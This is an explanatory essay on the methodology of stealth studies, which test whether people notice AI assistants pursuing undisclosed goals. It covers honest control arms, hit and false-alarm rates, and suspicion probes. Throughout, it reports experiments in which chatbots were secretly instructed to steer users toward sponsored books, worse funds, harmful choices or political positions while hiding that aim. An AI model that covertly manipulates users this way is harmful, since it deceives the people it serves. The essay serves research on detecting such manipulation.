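# False-Alarm Rates from Honest-Assistant Controls in Studies of Covert AI Goals

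## What a stealth study measures and why it needs an honest control

A stealth study tests whether people notice that an AI assistant is pursuing a goal it has not disclosed. Researchers give a chatbot secret instructions, such as to promote certain products, and let volunteers talk to it. Afterwards they ask the volunteers whether anything seemed wrong. People tend to cite the result as a single percentage, such as 30% of volunteers noticing.

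The percentage of participants who report suspicion is hard to interpret on its own, because people also report suspicion after talking to assistants that have nothing to hide. A careful study therefore has two groups, or "arms" as they are called in randomised trials: a covert arm, whose participants talk to an assistant with an undisclosed goal, and an honest arm, whose participants talk to one without. A suspicion report is any answer in which a participant says that the assistant was biased, was steering them or had an undisclosed goal. A stealth claim is the conclusion that people did not notice the hidden goal, or noticed it no more often than they suspected an honest assistant.

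A hidden goal is not necessarily harmful. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave some assistants a hidden goal that served the user's wellbeing and others a hidden goal that served the system's owner. Both kinds of assistant belong in a covert arm because the user does not know about either goal.

### How a session runs

Most of these experiments recruit online through paid research marketplaces such as Prolific. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. To recruit regular e-book readers without revealing the entry requirement, they placed the question about e-books in a long list about phones, streaming and podcasts. They also asked how often people used their devices for crossing the Atlantic Ocean, to catch applicants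 who were clicking at random. They admitted only workers who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception. This is sound ethics, but it may also fill the sample with people who half expect a trick, whichever assistant they get.

The researchers then need a cover story, which gives participants a reason to talk to the assistant without revealing what the researchers want to know. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, presented their experiment as research on personalised AI help with decisions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, told some participants they were beta-testing an investment platform and others they were trying out a health platform. For a third task, on public policy, the team invented civic non-profits and barred participants from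 leaving the browser window so they couldn't look the organisations up.

Participants usually record their opinions before the conversation. They might rate how true a statement is on a scale from 0 to 100, or score each of four products. Shen and colleagues put distractor questions at the start of the study to make the ratings less likely to prime what followed.

The software then randomly assigns each person to a version of the assistant. The versions differ in their system prompt, the instructions that the operator writes and the user never sees. Each catalogue search gave the bookshop assistant five titles, one of them randomly marked as sponsored. In the persuasion conditions, its prompt instructed it to make that title more attractive than the rest and, in all but one of those conditions, to keep the sponsorship secret. Sabour and colleagues used a scoring system that awarded 100 points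 if the user came to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. Conversations are short. Shen and colleagues allowed five to ten exchanges, while Sabour and colleagues required at least ten turns.

How blatant the assistant is depends on whoever writes its prompt. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns users about manipulation as it happens, and tested it on 12 volunteers before the main experiment with 488 people. The early assistant pushed so openly that volunteers often recognised its intent without any warning, so the team made it subtler. The share of people who notice therefore depends on the prompt at least as much as on how alert they are.

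After the chat, participants make their choice or repeat their ratings, then answer questions about the experience, including some that measure suspicion. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, yes or no. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the assistant had favoured from a list of everything it had recommended. This measures identification accuracy, which is how often suspicious people correctly name what the assistant was promoting. Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe what the assistant had been trying to achieve. Both teams asked before revealing anything. A participant who says "I thought so" after the reveal may just be agreeing with what the researchers have explained.

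The session ends with a debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood. Some teams collect more data at this point. Smith and colleagues first disclosed the assistant's hidden incentive, had participants rate its advice again, and then explained the whole study. In the bookshop experiment, participants had earlier chosen between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and they could now choose again. Among those whose assistant had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points.

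### Where the design comes from

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains an early version of this set-up in AI safety testing. In its "hidden agenda" tasks, a model acted as an ordinary assistant while trying to get the user to do something for an undisclosed reason, such as clicking a link or running a piece of code. The natural score for such a task is how often people comply, which measures the model's influence. It doesn't show whether they were suspicious, because a wary person may still click and a person who refuses may just be busy. A claim about stealth needs a question about suspicion and an honest arm, neither of which compliance rates can replace, so anyone citing the tasks for such a claim would need to check the paper for both.

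Later work by Akbulut and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, shows how large such testing has become. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The work describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document the developer published to describe the model. About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and another third talked to a model that had the goal without those instructions. The rest had no conversation and instead turned over information cards that the researchers had slanted towards one side of the question.

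That comparison suits the team's question of whether talking to a model moves people more than reading slanted text does. It often did, but on health topics the model without orders to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The design cannot show how often people wrongly suspect an honest assistant. Participants rated the model on qualities such as objectivity and helpfulness, but nobody in the control group talked to an assistant, so there are no ratings of an honest one for comparison.

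### Hits and false alarms

With an honest arm, every participant falls into one of four cells. Suppose a team puts 100 people in each arm and asks all of them whether the assistant seemed to be steering them. The figures below are invented.

| | Suspicion report | No suspicion report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert arm | 30 (hits) | 70 (misses) | 100 |
| Honest arm | 5 (false alarms) | 95 (correct rejections) | 100 |

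The hit rate is the share of covert-arm participants who give a suspicion report, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false-alarm rate, or baseline, is the share of honest-arm participants who do so, here 5%. The denominator for each rate is the total for its own row. Pooling the rows would give 35 suspicious participants out of 200, a figure that can't be used to compare the two arms.

Sampling error aside, random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the assistant they met, so about five of the 30 suspicious people in the covert arm would probably have been suspicious anyway. The other 25 or so responded to something the covert assistant did. They were a sizeable minority of the arm, though most people in it did not become suspicious. A suspicion report is also informative in this example, because 30 of the 35 people who gave one, or 86%, had been talking to an assistant with a hidden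 goal.

If 30 of the 100 people in the honest arm also report suspicion and the covert arm is unchanged, a press release could still say that 30% noticed. But the hidden goal has not raised the rate of suspicion reports. Half of the 60 reports come from people whose assistant was honest, so a report is no better than a coin toss for telling which assistant someone had. The 30% figure is evidence that some users could see the covert behaviour if the baseline is 5%, but evidence that users could not tell the difference if the baseline is also 30%.

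The same arithmetic applies to high hit rates. If 60% of covert-arm participants say they noticed something, but 60% of the honest arm say so too, the hit rate is not evidence that the covert assistant hid its goal badly.

### Influence, noticing and the comparison with an honest assistant

Reports of these experiments often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that the assistant changed what people chose or believed, that people did not notice, and that people noticed no more than they would have with an honest assistant.

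Researchers can measure influence by comparing people's choices and ratings, without asking them about suspicion. Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people either financial or emotional dilemmas. In the emotional ones, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral assistant and in 42.3% of cases after talking to one with a hidden objective. This method needs a comparison group, but that group doesn't have to talk to an honest assistant. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had a shopping assistant steer some people towards one product and some towards the other. From the gap between the groups, they estimated that about 36% of people would change their choice if the steering were reversed.

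Influence also does not depend on people failing to notice it. The effect in that experiment was weaker among participants who said they had noticed the steering, but it was still there. Salvi and colleagues tested this more directly by warning one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelling those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got the same sales pitch with no warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. A large shift in behaviour is therefore no evidence of stealth, because people can recognise a sales pitch and still be swayed by it.

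The claim that people did not notice rests on the hit rate, the share of participants who suspected an assistant that was steering them, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Despite the phrase "Without Detection" in their title, Werner and colleagues found that around 61% of participants believed the assistant had tried to influence them, and 39% did not. The main text gives no comparable figure for an assistant that steered nobody. If 10% of people would have suspected such an assistant, most participants noticed the steering and the title is wrong for most of them. If 60% would have, the title may be right, and for more people than the 39% who did not suspect influence.

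A low hit rate is easier to interpret, but still ambiguous. In the bookshop, 22.3% of people reported bias when the assistant promoted books openly, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide the persuasion. Those figures put a rough ceiling on how many people could have noticed and been willing to say so, but they do not show how many of the 14.6% had noticed anything real. The study's published accuracy figures imply that roughly one person in ten also reported bias when the assistant described every book neutrally, although that chat still listed sponsored books first, so it is not a clean honest control. Much of the 14.6% could therefore be people who would have reported bias anyway.

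The claim "no more often than with an honest assistant" is partly about the false-alarm rate, so it cannot be tested without a comparison group that talks to an honest assistant. Smith and colleagues randomised their participants properly, but both groups talked to the same manipulative assistant, one with a warning interface and one without. The experiment showed that warnings reduce influence, with belief moving 78% less towards the assistant's goal, but it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

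Sabour and colleagues did include a neutral assistant. They never asked participants about hidden motives, but they read the open comments for any mention of them. In the financial scenarios, nobody who had talked to the neutral assistant mentioned hidden motives, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked to the simpler manipulative assistant and 28.9% of those whose manipulative assistant had a list of psychological tactics. Only one of the two forms of stealth claim is therefore true here. Most people in the covert arms voiced no suspicion, but they were more suspicious than users of an honest assistant.

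The paper concludes that participants were "largely unaware" of the manipulation, partly because large majorities had found the manipulative assistants helpful. But people can find an assistant helpful and still know that it is manipulating them. A comparison with the study's own neutral arm would provide stronger evidence.

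## Choosing the honest comparison arm

Researchers can build an assistant without a hidden goal in more than one way, and their choice affects the baseline false-alarm rate. A chatbot that only answers factual questions will probably draw fewer suspicion reports than one that argues hard for a good recommendation, even though neither has a hidden goal. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers describe the assistant used in the honest arm.

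### Candidate controls

| Control | What a comparison with the covert arm isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Everything the researchers added to make the assistant covert | Tone, length and knowledge of the task may differ along with the goal |
| Assistant with instructions to serve the user | The hidden goal, if the rest of the prompt is the same | The instructions may make it unusually careful |
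| Assistant that persuades people to take their own best option | What the assistant pushes for, as opposed to how hard it pushes | The task needs an option that is clearly best |
| Assistant that discloses its goal | Secrecy | Participants have a real goal to report, so there are no false alarms to count |
| Non-chat interface | The conversation itself | There is no assistant to suspect |

An unmodified model, run exactly as its developer supplies it, is suitable for testing whether users can tell a tampered assistant from the ordinary product. But a covert prompt usually contains much besides the goal, such as a role, a list of products and rules about tone. If the honest arm has none of these, participants' trust in it may differ for reasons unrelated to the hidden goal. For example, a shopping assistant without a catalogue might recommend things the shop does not sell, which people might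 find odd.

The best default control for testing a stealth claim is an assistant told to serve the user, because its prompt can match the covert prompt in everything except the goal. Sabour and colleagues used one, telling their neutral agent to give unbiased help and reassurance and to optimise for the user's benefit. The match was imperfect because the manipulative agents also had to reason about each user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, a step the paper describes only for them. Participants may have reacted to how this step changed the conversation as well as to the hidden goal.

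An assistant that discloses its goal can show how well the suspicion question works, although it cannot supply a baseline. Suppose only 70% of people shown a clear sponsorship notice say that the assistant was biased. Some of the others will have missed the notice or misread the question. A hit rate of 60% in the covert arm would then be close to the highest rate the question could detect.

Researchers could ask people in a non-chat control, such as the card readers in Akbulut et al., whether the material seemed slanted, but their answers would measure suspicion of the study in general.

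### A persuader that serves the user

An assistant with a hidden goal usually also pushes harder than an ordinary one, so some participants may report suspicion only because they dislike sales talk. Researchers can separate this dislike from suspicion of a hidden goal by using a comparison assistant that pushes just as hard for the user's best option, provided they know which option is best.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a task with a clear answer. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictional index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. For someone investing x units per period, the final value is proportional to (x − 2)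 × 0.91 with provider A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B. Someone investing 45 units should therefore choose A (39.1 versus 37.8), and someone investing 100 should choose B (91.2 versus 89.2). The two providers are equal at about 66.7 units. Movements in the index multiply both values by the same amount, so the better choice doesn't depend on the market or on the person's appetite for risk.

The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, had access to the amount each participant was investing and what both providers charged. Its prompt instructed it to promote one provider, which the software picked at random, but specified no arguments or tactics. Participants did not know about this instruction. Because the provider was random, the same prompt led to good advice for some people and bad advice for others. Without any advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider, compared with 87.2% when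 the chatbot promoted the better provider and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

To use this design in a stealth study, a team would add a suspicion question and an assistant that gives information without pushing. Suppose 5% of participants suspect the informative assistant, 20% suspect the helpful persuader, which pushes for the better fund, and 30% suspect the assistant with the hidden goal, which pushes for the worse fund. The 15-point gap between the first two is a reaction to pushing, and only the remaining 10 points reflect what the assistant was pushing for. A team without the helpful persuader would attribute all 25 points to the hidden goal.

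The experiment provides no suspicion rate. According to the main text, its questionnaire covered participants' confidence in their choice, how much the advice had influenced them and how satisfied they were with it. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 4.08 when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Participants therefore had some sense of the difference, but they may have found the arguments for the worse provider less convincing without suspecting a motive.

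Greubel and colleagues call this version the neutral chatbot because they did not present it as a bank's chatbot, but it belongs in a covert arm. It always promoted a provider because of an undisclosed instruction, and when its advice was good, that instruction only happened to suit the user. An honest version would work out which provider was better and tell the user openly that it was recommending it. This should be feasible, since the model picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test queries when the team asked it to.

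In another version, the team presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told participants that someone representing the bank would get a bonus that depended on their choice. They did not say which provider would trigger the bonus. The chatbot was about as persuasive as before. 90.0% of people chose the better provider when it promoted that one, and 35.2% did when it promoted the other. Partial disclosure may raise suspicion even where it doesn't change choices, which is relevant to a well-known shopping experiment that had no honest arm.

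### Two covert arms and no honest one

Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the United Kingdom spend ten minutes with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, then asked which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The books had similar prices and ratings, so few people were likely to start with a strong preference. The researchers used the same prompt to steer one group towards each book, swapping only the titles. They instructed the assistant to emphasise the strengths of one book, gently point out the weaknesses of the other, keep the strategy secret and never lie.

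The team left out a neutral group, reasoning that its results would always fall between those of the two steering groups. That assumption is reasonable, though not safe, for book choices, but it fails for suspicion. Steering towards either book should raise suspicion, so people with a neutral assistant would probably report less of it than either steering group.

After choosing a book, participants said yes or no when asked whether they felt the assistant "was trying to influence your choice towards a particular book", and the 61% who reported noticing the steering are those who said yes. The supplement shows why the missing baseline could be high. An honest bookseller also recommends particular books, so someone who asked for a realistic story and heard mostly about *Norwegian Wood* could truthfully say yes. To avoid deceiving participants, the team had also told them all that the assistant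 represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, which gave anyone who remembered it a reason to say yes before the chat began.

Participants who said yes then had to name the book, with the chance of a £2 bonus if both answers were right. Of these, 96.3% named the correct one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the suspicious participants were not just guessing. If everyone who said yes either knew the answer or guessed, about 7% of them guessed, because half of the guessers would be wrong and 3.7% of the answers were. That is between 4% and 5% of all participants.

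Identification accuracy shows that people knew which book the assistant favoured, but it does not show that they would have trusted an honest assistant, so it should not be treated as the false-alarm rate. The assistant mentioned the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about nine times, so even a person who suspects every sales assistant could have worked out which one to name. A user of an honest assistant could name the book it recommended just as easily.

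The team could easily have added an honest arm by keeping the prompt's lists of both books' strengths and weaknesses and its rules about tone, removing the steering instructions, and telling the assistant to recommend whichever book fitted the reader's tastes. The sentence about the seller's preferences would have been harder to handle. Keeping it in the honest arm would mislead participants, because that assistant would ignore those preferences, and removing it from the covert arms would introduce the deception that the team wanted to avoid. Either choice is defensible, as long as participants in every arm read the same instructions.

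### Matching the arms

The hidden goal should be the only difference between the arms that participants could react to. Both arms should use the same version of the same model, because models differ in ordinary habits such as flattery or odd phrasing. They should also have the same name, appearance and description on the screen, and each topic should come up equally often in both.

Conversation length matters because a longer chat gives people more chances to notice something that sounds wrong. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, conversations averaged just under 11 turns, with no detectable difference between groups. Fixing the number of turns helps, but small differences in length can remain. In the Murakami experiment, the bookshop assistant's messages averaged 132 words in one group and 125 in the other, even though the prompts were mirror images.

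Correcting for length afterwards, by comparing only conversations that were equally long, can remove part of what the study is trying to measure. A hidden goal may cause an assistant to talk more, and the extra talk may be what makes people suspicious.

Differences in assistants' access to personal data are easy to overlook. Sabour and colleagues gave all their assistants, including the neutral one, each participant's scores on a personality test. If only the manipulative assistants had received the scores, some people might have become suspicious because the assistant seemed to have too much information about them. An honest assistant with the same data could provoke that suspicion too.

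### Randomising from the same pool at the same time

The software should assign people to the honest and covert arms at random as they arrive, so that both arms run over the same days. A news story about secret adverts in chatbots could make people more suspicious of every assistant overnight. If the honest arm ran the week before the story and the covert arm the week after, the covert arm would have a higher rate of suspicion even if nobody had noticed anything about the assistant. The reverse order could make a covert assistant seem harder to detect than it is. Developers may also update a model between the two weeks.

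Greubel and colleagues ran their treatments one after another because several needed live matching between pairs of participants. Each treatment took one or two weekdays and started at about the same time of day. The groups still differed on some measured characteristics, which the team adjusted for in its regressions. Such adjustments can account for age or education, but a suspicion study would also have to account for how distrustful participants were before the study, which is harder to measure.

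Another difference was that people had to wait for a partner only in the treatments with live matching. Some gave up while waiting, so those groups may have ended up with more patient participants. The comparison between good and bad advice avoids these problems because the software picked the promoted provider at random within each treatment.

The participant pool matters for similar reasons. Sabour and colleagues recruited through WeChat, a Chinese social media platform, and the UK-based platform Prolific, then assigned people at random while balancing demographic and psychological measures across the groups. If they had recruited the neutral group from WeChat and the manipulative groups from Prolific, any difference in suspicion between the two sets of users would have looked like an effect of the assistant. A team that borrows its baseline from another study faces the same problem, and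 the model and question usually differ too.

### Neutral assistants also change people's choices

A well-matched control can still influence people. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after the conversation. The third version of the paper gives two figures for how often users of the neutral agent shifted to a harmful option: 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.

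The lower figure is probably correct, because it fits the paper's reported effect size. Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, equals 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₂. The results section reports 61.4% for the simpler manipulative agent and 28.3% for the neutral one, which gives the published value of 0.68. The abstract's percentages, 62.3% and 35.8%, would give 0.54.

The 28.3% figure overstates how often the neutral agent talked people out of a good choice, because it includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the agent, since the study had no group that rated the options twice without a conversation. In 31.7% of cases, people shifted towards the good option. In the emotional scenarios, 28.2% of cases improved, more than twice the share that got worse. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their control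 may have its own biases.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found a clearer slant. They randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after discussing them with the model. Before the experiment, the neutral version had scored as centrist on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places answers on economic and social scales, and had declined to take a position on 76% of the questions.

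On topics that liberals tend to support, however, such as the Lacey Act (a US law against wildlife trafficking), the neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The shift was large enough that the deliberately liberal model had no detectable further effect. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model's regression coefficient was 0.01 for Democrats and 0.20 for Republicans, while the conservative model's were 1.44 and 1.42. The neutral group therefore ended up level with the liberal group, not between the two biased groups as Werner and colleagues assumed a neutral group always would.

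This does not necessarily mean that the model was pushing a view, because accurate information can also change opinions in one direction. About 81% of participants' opening questions asked what the topic was, and people may support a wildlife law more once they know what it does. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people had no signals from party leaders on these little-known issues, which left them freer to depart from their usual politics.

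An assistant can therefore be honest, in the sense of having no undisclosed goal, and still have a slant or influence people. A Republican who said that the neutral model leaned left might have been right, but the answer would still count as a false alarm because nobody had given the model a hidden political goal. Alongside the baseline, researchers should report how much the honest assistant changed people's choices, so that readers can judge how much of the suspicion may have been justified.

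### Checking the control's transcripts

Researchers also need to read what the control said to people, because an assistant may not follow every instruction in its prompt. The prompt template that Werner and colleagues published tells the assistant throughout to favour one book, except for a line that tells it to steer towards the other. The assistant followed the main instruction anyway, judging by how often it mentioned each book. An honest shopping assistant should mention both books about equally often across many conversations, unless what users asked for explains the difference.

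Before anyone takes part, a team can run the honest prompt on hundreds of invented users and see what it recommends, much as Greubel and colleagues tested whether their model could find the better provider. If the control recommends one product to nearly everybody, the prompt should be revised.

After the study, people or language models can rate the transcripts without knowing which arm each one came from. Werner and colleagues had three other models look for particular sales behaviours. The list included personalised discounts, which the assistant was never supposed to offer, to catch raters that marked every behaviour as present. The raters found no discounts and, by majority vote, found persuasion techniques in 98% of conversations. But all the conversations came from assistants that were steering, so it is unclear how many ordinary book recommendations the raters would have labelled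 as persuasion.

Fisher and colleagues did have neutral transcripts to compare. In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money between four public services with the model's advice. The team used GPT-4 to label persuasion techniques in these conversations and checked a sample by hand. All three versions of the model often appealed to values and authority, and the mix of techniques did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.07). Their emphasis clearly differed, however. For instance, the conservative model talked more about security and defence than the neutral one. Raters who look only for manipulative tactics could therefore miss a slanted control, so they should also record which considerations the assistant raises and which it leaves out.

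If a pilot shows that the honest assistant's replies are slanted, the team can rewrite the prompt and test it again. After the main study, the team should keep any slanted conversations in the honest arm and report how common they were. Deleting them would undo the randomisation, because participants whose questions led to slanted replies may differ from the others.

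## Asking participants whether they were suspicious

Researchers can get very different rates of suspicion from the same conversations, depending on how they ask. A participant who writes nothing about bias in a comment box may still say yes when asked directly whether the assistant was biased. Both answers can be sincere, because the participant may not have considered bias until asked about it.

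Psychologists call such questions suspicion probes and have used them for decades to find out whether volunteers saw through a cover story. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, typical probes ask what the experiment was about, whether anything seemed strange and how the experiment may have influenced the person's behaviour. Psychologists often start with general questions and end with pointed ones. A stealth study can do the same with questions about the assistant. Each invented question below suggests more strongly than the one above it that something was wrong.

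| Instrument | Sample wording | Counts as a suspicion report | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted comment | "Do you have any comments about the session?" | "It kept bringing up the same fund." | "The chat window froze twice." |
| Open question | "What do you think the assistant was trying to do?" | "Get me to pick provider B whatever I said." | "Help me compare the fees." |
| Rating scale | "The assistant was steering me towards a particular choice." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | A rating at or above the cut-off | A rating below it |
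| Yes/no question | "Was the assistant biased towards any of the options?" | "Yes" | "No" or "Not sure" |
| Request to name the goal | "Which option, if any, was the assistant promoting for reasons it did not tell you?" | Any option | "None" |

Each question needs its own page, and participants should not be able to go back and change a mild answer after reading a more pointed question. Researchers should report a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every measure.

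### Unprompted comments and the truth default

A comment box that doesn't mention the assistant's motives will produce few false alarms, but it will also miss many people who could have said something was wrong. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) offers an explanation. It proposes that people generally presume that what others tell them is honest, without weighing up each statement. The thought that they perhaps shouldn't believe someone "does not even come to mind", Levine writes, until something triggers it. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) found that people seldom assess honesty without a prompt.

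The theory is about people talking to people, but Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, extends it to AI and argues that users do not consider whether what they read is true unless a trigger prompts them to. If so, a participant who leaves the comment box empty may never have considered whether the assistant was honest.

Not everyone accepts that people have such a default. Levine and Street compare the theory with a rival in *Lie–truth judgments*. The rival, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people judge truth and lying in the same way, by weighing whatever information they have. On that account, someone who has heard about adverts in chatbots might doubt an assistant that did nothing unusual. Neither theory implies that people will write down their doubts without being asked.

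Unprompted false alarms are rare, so researchers should not compare them with hits from a more direct question. For example, Sabour and colleagues found no false alarms in open comments about their neutral assistant in the financial scenarios, but this is weak evidence of how many people would have answered yes to a direct question about bias.

### Open questions and rating scales

An open question about the assistant's purpose makes every participant think about that purpose without suggesting it was improper. It should produce more hits than a comment box, while false alarms should stay fairly low because participants can easily answer "it was trying to help me". Smith and colleagues used good neutral wording, asking participants what they "think the AI assistant was trying to achieve during this conversation".

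Their question was less well placed. Participants had just rated whether the advice was biased towards a particular conclusion, and before the chat they had rated whether AI assistants are generally honest about their aims. Anyone who then wrote about a hidden agenda may have got the idea from the questionnaire. This did little harm because the experiment used the answers only for exploration, but a stealth study should ask its open question first and leave questions about trust in AI until the end.

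A rating scale presents the accusation to every participant and lets them agree with it slightly, which is useful because suspicion comes in degrees. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper about deception and autism, explains that in truth-default theory, a strong enough trigger makes a person suspicious and leads them to examine the message, but they go back to believing it if the evidence falls short of a threshold. Someone who briefly wondered about a sales pitch and dismissed the thought might choose 3 on a seven-point scale and never mention it in an open answer. However, researchers have to decide which ratings count as suspicion.

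### Yes/no questions and naming the goal

A yes/no question makes people with mild doubts choose a side, so the hit and false-alarm rates both depend heavily on the wording. Some people call any preference "bias", while others use the word only for an unfair one. Salvi and colleagues asked about bias or promotional steering even in the group that had read a warning and seen "Sponsored" labels. The detection score in that group was only 35.1%, but it required people both to report bias and to name the right books. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion was not bias. A low hit rate on such a question therefore does not show that people were unaware of the promotion.

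Questions that supply a motive are riskier still. Asking "Was the assistant being paid to promote a product?" gives participants a reason for distrust that many would not have thought of. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports that people were less inclined to believe statements about sexual harassment after reading that the speaker might have a motive to lie, unless the statements were of high quality. Participants could likewise become less inclined to trust an honest assistant's recommendation, which would add false alarms.

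Asking participants to name the hidden goal most strongly implies that there was one, so the list of answers needs a "none" option. The answers are most useful for checking suspicions participants have already reported. In the bookshop experiment, participants who reported bias identified sponsored books with 80.1% accuracy when the chatbot was promoting them, compared with 37.6% when it only listed them first.

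Salvi and colleagues gave everyone who reported no bias an accuracy of zero and averaged the scores. Their 17.9% detection rate for open persuasion is roughly the 22.3% who reported bias multiplied by that group's 80.1% accuracy. This kind of score cannot provide a baseline, because an honest assistant promotes nothing, so participants in the honest arm have no right item to name. A better method is to have the software secretly mark a random item in each honest conversation as a dummy target. The share of suspicious honest-arm participants who name the dummy shows how often people would be right by luck.

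### How the question itself creates suspicion

Participants look for clues about what researchers want, which psychologists call demand characteristics. A question about bias is a strong clue. A helpful volunteer who reads "Did you notice any bias?" may conclude that there was some and search their memory for it. Ito and Morinaga (2016) explain in *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition* that asking people to judge who is lying can itself act as a trigger in truth-default theory.

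A leading question can distort the comparison even when both arms are asked it. Suppose that 30% of the covert arm and 5% of the honest arm suspected the assistant before anyone asked, and that the question leads 20% of the remaining people in each arm to say yes. The hit rate rises to 44% (30 + 0.2 × 70) and the false-alarm rate to 24% (5 + 0.2 × 95), so the gap narrows from 25 points to 20. In general, if the hit rate and false-alarm rate were h and f before the question, and it leads the same share q of unsuspecting people in both arms to say yes, the gap shrinks from h − f to (1 − q)(h − f). A leading question can therefore raise the hit rate while making the covert assistant look more like the honest one. In practice, the share may be larger in the covert arm, since people there have more real evidence to remember, and the gap could then widen.

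Prompting does not make everyone suspicious. Levine's IAI essay *When to believe lies* summarises hundreds of experiments in which people sorted truths from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, and they believed more often than they doubted even though the researchers had warned them about possible deceit. A stronger push towards distrust may make people less accurate. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people judged both truths and lies less accurately after the researchers had made them distrustful. Their explanation is that distrust makes people rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, disputes this, arguing that such cues are usually uninformative, not systematically misleading. Until someone settles this, it is safer to avoid alarming wording, which might lower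 the hit rate as well as raise the baseline.

The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* also offers direct evidence that suspicion probes may be less suggestive than critics fear. Before giving the probe, the researchers told some participants that the study had involved deception. The admission did not increase reported suspicion, and the suspicions participants described did not reflect what the researchers had admitted. But the participants who were not told also received the probe, and if the probe alone had already set everyone looking for a trick, the admission would have added little. These were also suspicions about an experiment, and people may be more willing to accuse a chatbot than a researcher.

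A team can measure the effect of its wording by asking a random half of each arm the yes/no question straight after the chat and asking the other half the milder questions first. Any difference between the two halves of the honest arm is due to the questionnaire.

### Asking before the debriefing

The preprint does not show that it is safe to ask after the debriefing, because a general admission of deception is much vaguer than a debriefing. A debriefing tells people in the covert arm exactly what the assistant was trying to do, and tells people in the honest arm that their assistant had no hidden goal. With hindsight, people in the covert arm can claim to have known all along, while those in the honest arm have a reason to withdraw their suspicions. This raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate, so the assistant looks easier to detect than it was.

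Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* follows the usual order in psychology, in which the experimenter gently probes for suspicions before explaining the deception. Smith and colleagues collected two sets of advice ratings, but only the set from before the reveal could count towards a hit rate.

### Suspicion that people keep to themselves

Demand characteristics can also make people hide what they know. *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a pilot study in which seven students received false feedback on a task. A graduate student who knew about the deception filled in for an eighth participant who had cancelled. When the experimenter left the room, the seven compared their results, which they had been told not to do, and worked out that the feedback was false. The experimenter later announced that the study had involved deception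 and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious, but none of the seven said they had.

The participants may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules, which isn't a concern for someone alone with a chatbot. But Taylor and Shepperd also suggest reasons that apply to almost any study, including wanting to be a "good subject" who doesn't spoil the experiment and fearing looking foolish. If half of the suspicious people in both arms keep quiet, true suspicion rates of 30% and 5% are reported as 15% and 2.5%, and the gap halves. Over-eager agreement also shrinks the gap, so both favour a claim that users could not tell the assistants apart.

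Taylor and Shepperd propose rewarding people for voicing suspicions or guessing correctly, and Werner and colleagues paid for correct answers. In a study with an honest arm, a bonus only for naming a hidden goal would give people a reason to invent one. The team should pay for accuracy in both arms, counting "none" as the correct answer in the honest arm. When introducing the questions, the team can also tell participants that suspicion will not affect their pay and that some assistants had no hidden goal.

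### When suspicious participants are right

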